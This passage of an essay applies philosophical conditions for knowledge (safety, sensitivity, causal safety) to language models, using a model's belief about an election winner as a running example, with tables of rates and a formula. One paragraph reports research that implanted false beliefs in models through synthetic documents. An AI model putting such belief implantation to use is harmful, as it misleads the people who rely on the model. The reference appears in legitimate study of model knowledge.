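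This assumes that the basis of the belief is "learning from a page about the election". If the basis is "learning from the honest reporter's page", the belief is safe too.

### Fake barns and fabricated pages

The honest page is like the real barn that Henry sees in a district full of fakes. Henry and the model each get the truth from a genuine source that they could not have told apart from a fake, though Henry's belief, unlike the model's, may be insensitive as well as unsafe.

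Goldman points out that error is possible anywhere, since someone could put up a fake barn in any field, and that the fakes around Henry make this possibility relevant. But he also asks whether it would be relevant if the only fakes were in Sweden. One view is that Henry's circumstances determine exactly which alternatives matter. Another is that the word "know" is too imprecise for that, and the alternatives people take seriously depend partly on their own situation, such as whether they have just been discussing Descartes's evil demon. Goldman was attracted to the second view but remained officially neutral.

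People also disagree about whether Henry lacks knowledge. Vandenburgh's *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge* cites experimental evidence from Colaco and colleagues (2014) that many people think the observer in such cases does know. Opinions shift with details such as whether Henry was within walking distance of a fake. If Henry knows, the model that read the honest page probably knows too. In that case, either the situations with fakes are not close enough to matter or knowledge doesn't require safety.

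Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, suggests that generative AI could create real cases of this kind. If enough of the news stories and photographs on social media are fake, we can't know that a genuine one is genuine without further evidence. Similarly, a model's belief could become unsafe just because fabricated pages multiplied, even if the page it learned from stayed the same.

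### Why a feature flip cannot test safety

Flipping R removes the model's belief that Ruiz won. Safety depends only on close situations in which the model has that belief, so the run with R flipped is not one of them, whatever the model answers.

Conversely, she could take a model trained on honest reports of Ruiz's defeat and set R to encode a victory. The model would falsely believe that Ruiz won, but because of her intervention rather than any report. This belief has a different basis from the original one, so it doesn't count against the original's safety. If it did, hardly any belief would be safe, since someone with enough control over a brain or a computer could presumably produce almost any belief in a situation where it is false.

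Safety also depends on the model's surroundings. Vandenburgh imagines a system that diagnoses Covid from chest x-rays but mistakes SARS for Covid. In a hospital with hardly any SARS patients, its correct diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, the same system, unchanged, makes unsafe Covid diagnoses even when they are correct, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS.

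A belief can be safe even if the model uses irrelevant information to form it. Vandenburgh gives the example of a program that receives two numbers, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and has to report x. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if z is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. When x is 1, changing y changes z, so the calculation depends on something irrelevant. But z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, so the answer is always right. Finding that a model uses an irrelevant feature is therefore a reason to look for errors, but doesn't by itself show that the model's belief is unsafe.

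Flips can help check whether the model forms its belief on the same basis in different situations, which is part of a safety test. If flipping R changes the answer in one situation but not in another, the basis may differ between them. This is only suggestive, because a backup component could produce the same pattern.

### What to vary

To test safety, the researcher varies the circumstances in which the model comes to believe p and counts how often the belief is false. For the election, she could vary the following:

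| What she varies | What could easily have been different |
|---|---|
| The wording of the question | The user might have phrased it another way |
| Distractors, meaning irrelevant text in the prompt | The user might have mentioned something else first |
| The random choices in generating the answer | The software might have picked other tokens |
| The training seed and the order of the documents | Training might have gone slightly differently |
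| The sources in the corpus | The developers might have kept other pages |
| The vote, and whatever follows from it | A few people might have voted differently |

The first three are cheap to vary. The others require training new models, which is probably practical only for small ones.

If the researcher varies everything except the vote, Ruiz wins in every variant, so the belief that she won can't be false and automatically gets a perfect safety score. In some variants the model may have no view about who won, but these bear on adherence. In others it may believe that the opponent won. On Sosa's version of safety, this doesn't make the belief that Ruiz won unsafe, because it is a different belief. For Pritchard and Williamson, at least in some of their formulations, false beliefs in other propositions also count against safety if S forms them in the same way.

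In an example from Fierro and colleagues, a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but name Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". The belief that Berlin is the capital is safe on Sosa's version because it could not easily have been false. On the wider version it may be unsafe, because a slight change of wording leads the same model to a false answer. The wider version seems more useful to someone consulting a model, who wants the right answer, whatever it is. *Beware of Safety* similarly argues that epistemologists have confused a belief's being safely true with a believer's being safe from error.

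The researcher should therefore vary the fact itself wherever it could easily have been different, and combine this with the other changes. In the case with the honest page and the 99 fabricated ones, false beliefs that Ruiz won appear only when the researcher changes both the vote and the page.

The number of changed words doesn't measure how close a situation is. Vandenburgh makes the same point about x-rays. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, almost every pixel might be different, yet that situation is very close. A situation in which a hacker replaced a healthy patient's x-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's is remote, even though the two images would be identical. Likewise, the honest reporter could easily have written her article in completely different words, but if Ruiz won, changing only "won" to "lost" may produce an article she would never have published.

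Knowing what a model relies on can show the researcher where to look for errors. Vandenburgh describes work by DeGrave and colleagues (2021) on a Covid detector that had learned to use image details unrelated to the disease, such as the space above a patient's shoulders. They made test images that combined healthy lungs with the backgrounds of Covid patients' x-rays, and the detector did worse on them. If the researcher suspects that a language model names whichever candidate an article mentions first, she could train it on accurate articles that mention the loser first.

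The researcher also has to decide when an answer shows a belief. A model that gives "Ruiz" a probability of 0.97 and her opponent's name 0.03 will name the opponent about three times in a hundred, but it would be odd to say that it believes the opponent won in those cases. Fierro and colleagues define belief as high confidence in p relative to the alternatives. The researcher could use this definition and choose a threshold in advance.

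### Counting the false beliefs

Suppose the researcher has 1,000 variants that she considers close. Ruiz wins in 900 of them, and in 880 of those the model believes that she won. Ruiz loses in the other 100, but in 10 of those the model still believes that she won. In a second set of 1,000 variants, for an election that could have gone either way, Ruiz wins 500 and loses 500.

| | First set | Second set |
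|---|---|---|
| Ruiz won | 900 | 500 |
| Ruiz won and the model believes it | 880 | 480 |
| Ruiz lost | 100 | 500 |
| Ruiz lost but the model believes she won | 10 | 50 |
| Sensitivity rate | 90/100 = 0.90 | 450/500 = 0.90 |
| Adherence rate | 880/900 = 0.978 | 480/500 = 0.96 |
| Safety rate | 880/890 = 0.989 | 480/530 = 0.906 |

The sensitivity rate is the share of Ruiz's defeats in which the model avoids the false belief that she won. The safety rate is how often the model is right when it believes she won. The model avoids the false belief in 90% of defeats in both sets, but the second set has five times as many defeats, so more of the model's beliefs that she won are false.

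If b is the share of variants where p is true, a the adherence rate and s the sensitivity rate, then:

**Safety rate = ab / (ab + (1 − a*)(1 − b)), where a* = s**

In the first set, ab is 0.88 and the other term in the denominator is 0.01. If we change b to 0.5 and keep the other two rates fixed, the safety rate falls to 0.907. So nearly all of the difference between the two sets comes from how often Ruiz loses, which doesn't depend on how well the model responds to the vote. Including too few defeats makes the model look safer than it is, so a researcher needs evidence about the election, such as the margin of victory, to decide how many to include.

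These rates only approximate the conditions philosophers have in mind. Nozick's sensitivity depends on the closest defeat, which could be one of the 10 in the first set where the model is wrong. On Sosa's and Williamson's versions of safety, a single false belief in a close situation makes the belief unsafe, so even a belief with a rate of 0.989 is unsafe if all the variants are close. On Pritchard's version, it matters whether any of the 10 are *very* close. The researcher could give closer variants more weight, but she would have to choose the weights.

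Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, argues that safety depends on which possibilities are close, not on probability. He argues partly from the word's ordinary use. If you are safe from being shot by X, by Y and by anybody else, you are safe from being shot. But small risks of being shot by each person can add up to a large risk. Similarly, if a model has a hundred independent beliefs, each with a 0.989 chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is about a third. Williamson holds, however, that someone who safely believes each claim can safely believe them all together, if the combined belief rests on the separate ones.

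A high rate may also not be enough for knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* notes that someone who believes her lottery ticket will lose is right in the overwhelming majority of nearby situations. Her belief therefore meets a version of safety that requires truth in nearly all of them, yet many philosophers deny that she knows the ticket will lose before she hears the result. Defenders of a stricter version can also deny it by counting the situation where she wins as close, but they must then explain why small chances of error don't also rule out most of our knowledge of the future.

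### Stability is not safety

Checking whether a model keeps giving the same answer does not test safety. Suppose that in all 1,000 variants the model believes Ruiz won. The belief is completely stable, but its safety rate is 0.90 in the first set and 0.50 in the second, and its sensitivity rate is 0 in both. When a belief never changes, its safety rate is simply the share of variants in which it is true. If the model believes Ruiz won in only 50 of the variants, and she did win in all 50, the belief is unstable but has a perfect safety rate.

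Slocum and colleagues (2025) used synthetic documents to implant false beliefs in language models. These beliefs generally survived challenges, so they would pass a test of stability. Warning notices did little to weaken the plausible ones, which bears more directly on safety. If such documents were common, a model that learned something true from an accurate page might easily have believed something false on a similar basis.

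Kim and colleagues (2025) also provide some evidence about safety. They found that correct guesses in the prompt improved GPT-4o's answers. A guess that happened to be right could easily have been wrong, so any answer that depended on it may be unsafe. But most of the model's correct answers stayed correct when it was given misleading evidence, so many of them probably didn't depend on the guess.

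The year-by-year models of He and colleagues (2025) bear on adherence, because the models for 2015 onwards no longer named Obama as the president who took office in 2009. Whether the earlier models' belief was unsafe depends on the version of safety. Sosa's version doesn't count the later models' mistake, because they named someone else and so did not falsely believe that it was Obama. The wider version could count it, if training on a few more years of text is a small enough change.

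For beliefs about the present, the relevant variation may be over time. Elbadry and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect facts that have changed. This bears on safety because the model may hold the same belief on the same basis before and after a fact changes. A high probe score is a sign that the belief may have become false, but it doesn't show how easily a still-true belief could have been false.

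### Safety in mathematics

On Sosa's version, a belief in a mathematical truth is automatically safe, just as it is automatically sensitive, even if it is a guess. The wider versions avoid this result. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, and so comes to believe the first, which is true. Her belief could not have been false, but it is unsafe on the wider versions because the same method could easily have led her to believe the second, which is false.

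To test whether a model's belief that 1,009 is prime is safe, a researcher can ask it about nearby numbers and count the errors. Suppose the model calls every odd number prime unless it ends in 5. It will call eight of the odd numbers from 1,001 to 1,019 prime, but only 1,009, 1,013 and 1,019 are, so it will make five errors. These errors show that the model reached its true belief about 1,009 by a poor method.

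This test works only if the model uses the same method for the neighbouring numbers as for 1,009. It might recall 1,009 from a list of primes and guess the rest, and then its mistakes about the others would be weak evidence about this belief. Evidence about the model's internal processing could help, because the questions are more likely to be a fair comparison if the same features control all ten answers.

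### Safe luck and unsafe knowledge

Some beliefs are safe but still true by luck. Suppose Ruiz won with 80% of the vote, and the hasty editor named her because she came first on the ballot paper. She could not easily have lost, so the model's belief that she won is true in every close situation. The belief is therefore safe, even though the editor's report did not depend on the vote. Philosophers have raised the same objection with a broken thermometer that happens to show the right temperature of a substance that would explode at any other. It could not easily give a false reading, but nobody can learn the temperature from it.

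The wider versions of safety offer a partial answer. If the editor treats every election the same way, he will often be wrong about the close ones, and a model that learns from him will have false beliefs about them. But this answer works only if those elections count as similar enough to Ruiz's, and it fails if she is the only candidate he ever reports on.

Someone can also seem to know something even though their belief is unsafe. In a case based on an example by Juan Comesaña, Judy tells John that Andy's party will be at Andy's house. Andy doesn't want John to come and would move the party if he learned that Judy had invited John. By chance, John introduces himself to her as "Jack", so Andy never finds out and doesn't move the party. John could easily have given his real name and ended up with a false belief, yet he seems to know where the party is because Judy told him.

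In a similar case by Tomas Bogardus, someone reads a working atomic clock that the decay of a nearby isotope could easily have stopped. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Is Safety in Danger?*, replies that the case only confirms that safety must be relative to a method, and that we should distinguish methods partly by facts outside the believer. Reading a working clock and reading a stopped one could then be different methods, which would make the belief safe. This reply seems to help less with the party case, because Judy would have told John the same thing in the same way whichever name he gave.

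Defenders of safety also need to say how to decide which situations are close. Williamson accepts that there is no independent test, since whether we count a situation as close depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows. He thinks safety can still help us understand the structure of knowledge. But without an independent test, the condition is hard to use in an experiment, because the researcher would have to judge whether the model knows that Ruiz won before choosing the variants meant to test that knowledge.

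*Two Notions Of Safety* (Dutant, 2010) distinguishes counterfactual closeness, which concerns what could have happened in the particular circumstances, from normalised closeness, which concerns what happens in a range of normal situations. Suppose a normally careful editor was ill on election night and nearly published a guess, but recovered in time to check the result. On the counterfactual notion, the model could easily have learned from a guess, so a researcher would include that possibility in the test. On the normalised notion, the possibility may be too unusual to matter, in which case the researcher would leave it out.

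### Causal safety

Vandenburgh proposes to replace closeness with causal structure. His "causal safety" depends on the ways in which the usual causal link between a fact and the evidence for it can go wrong. For the election, let F be 1 if Ruiz won and D be 1 if the page the model learned from says that she did. The causal link can fail in two ways. U is 1 if something other than her victory causes the page to name her, and U′ is 1 if something prevents her victory from being reported. Then:

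**D = (F ∧ ¬U′) ∨ U**

This means that the page names Ruiz if she won and nothing suppressed the news, or if something else caused it to name her.

A belief is causally safe if it is true in every *causally relevant* situation where the evidence is the same. A situation is causally relevant if each error in it either actually occurred or is sufficiently probable given the evidence. It doesn't have to be close to the actual situation.

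With the honest editor, U is 0. If we suppose that false reports of victory are rare, the researcher can ignore situations where U is 1. In all the others, the page names Ruiz only if she won, so the model's belief is causally safe. With the hasty editor, U is actually 1, so a situation where Ruiz lost and the page still named her is relevant, even if she won by a landslide and her defeat is a remote possibility. The belief is not causally safe, which fits the impression that it was true by luck. Causal safety also gives the right result for Comesaña's party. Andy didn't move the party, and people rarely move parties after sending out invitations, so John's belief is causally safe.

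The table compares these verdicts with those of the other two conditions, using Sosa's version of safety.

| The model's belief | Sensitive? | Safe? | Causally safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest editor, close vote | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hasty editor, close vote | No | No | No |
| Hasty editor, landslide | No | Yes | No |
| One honest page among 99 fabricated ones, close vote | Yes | No | No, if we count errors among these pages |
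| No asteroid struck the town | No | Yes | Apparently not |

The last verdict follows because nothing connects the model's answer to what happened yesterday. Vandenburgh wants the same result for beliefs based only on statistics. Knowing that nine out of ten phone thieves are men is not enough to know that Jake, rather than Barbara, took your phone, even if he did. But it is less clear that the model fails to know there was no asteroid. Most of us would claim to know the same about a distant town we have had no news from since yesterday.

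Causal safety gives a researcher more definite questions to investigate. She can find out whether an error occurred in this case and how often such errors occur in general. Both questions are about the newspaper and the corpus at least as much as the model.

She still has to make some choices. Vandenburgh doesn't say where to set the threshold for a probable error, and he applies it to each error separately. So if fifty people say they will come to your party and each has a 10% chance of not turning up, your belief that all fifty will come can be causally safe, although the probability that it is true is about 0.5%.

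She also has to decide where to count the errors. False barns are rare in the world but common in Henry's district, and Vandenburgh prefers the local frequency, though he doesn't insist on it. What counts as local is less clear for a model trained on much of the internet. An error is very probable if she counts only the hundred pages about Ruiz's election, since 99 of them are fabricated. But fabrications may be rare enough to ignore among all the newspaper reports in the corpus, and the same belief would then be causally safe.
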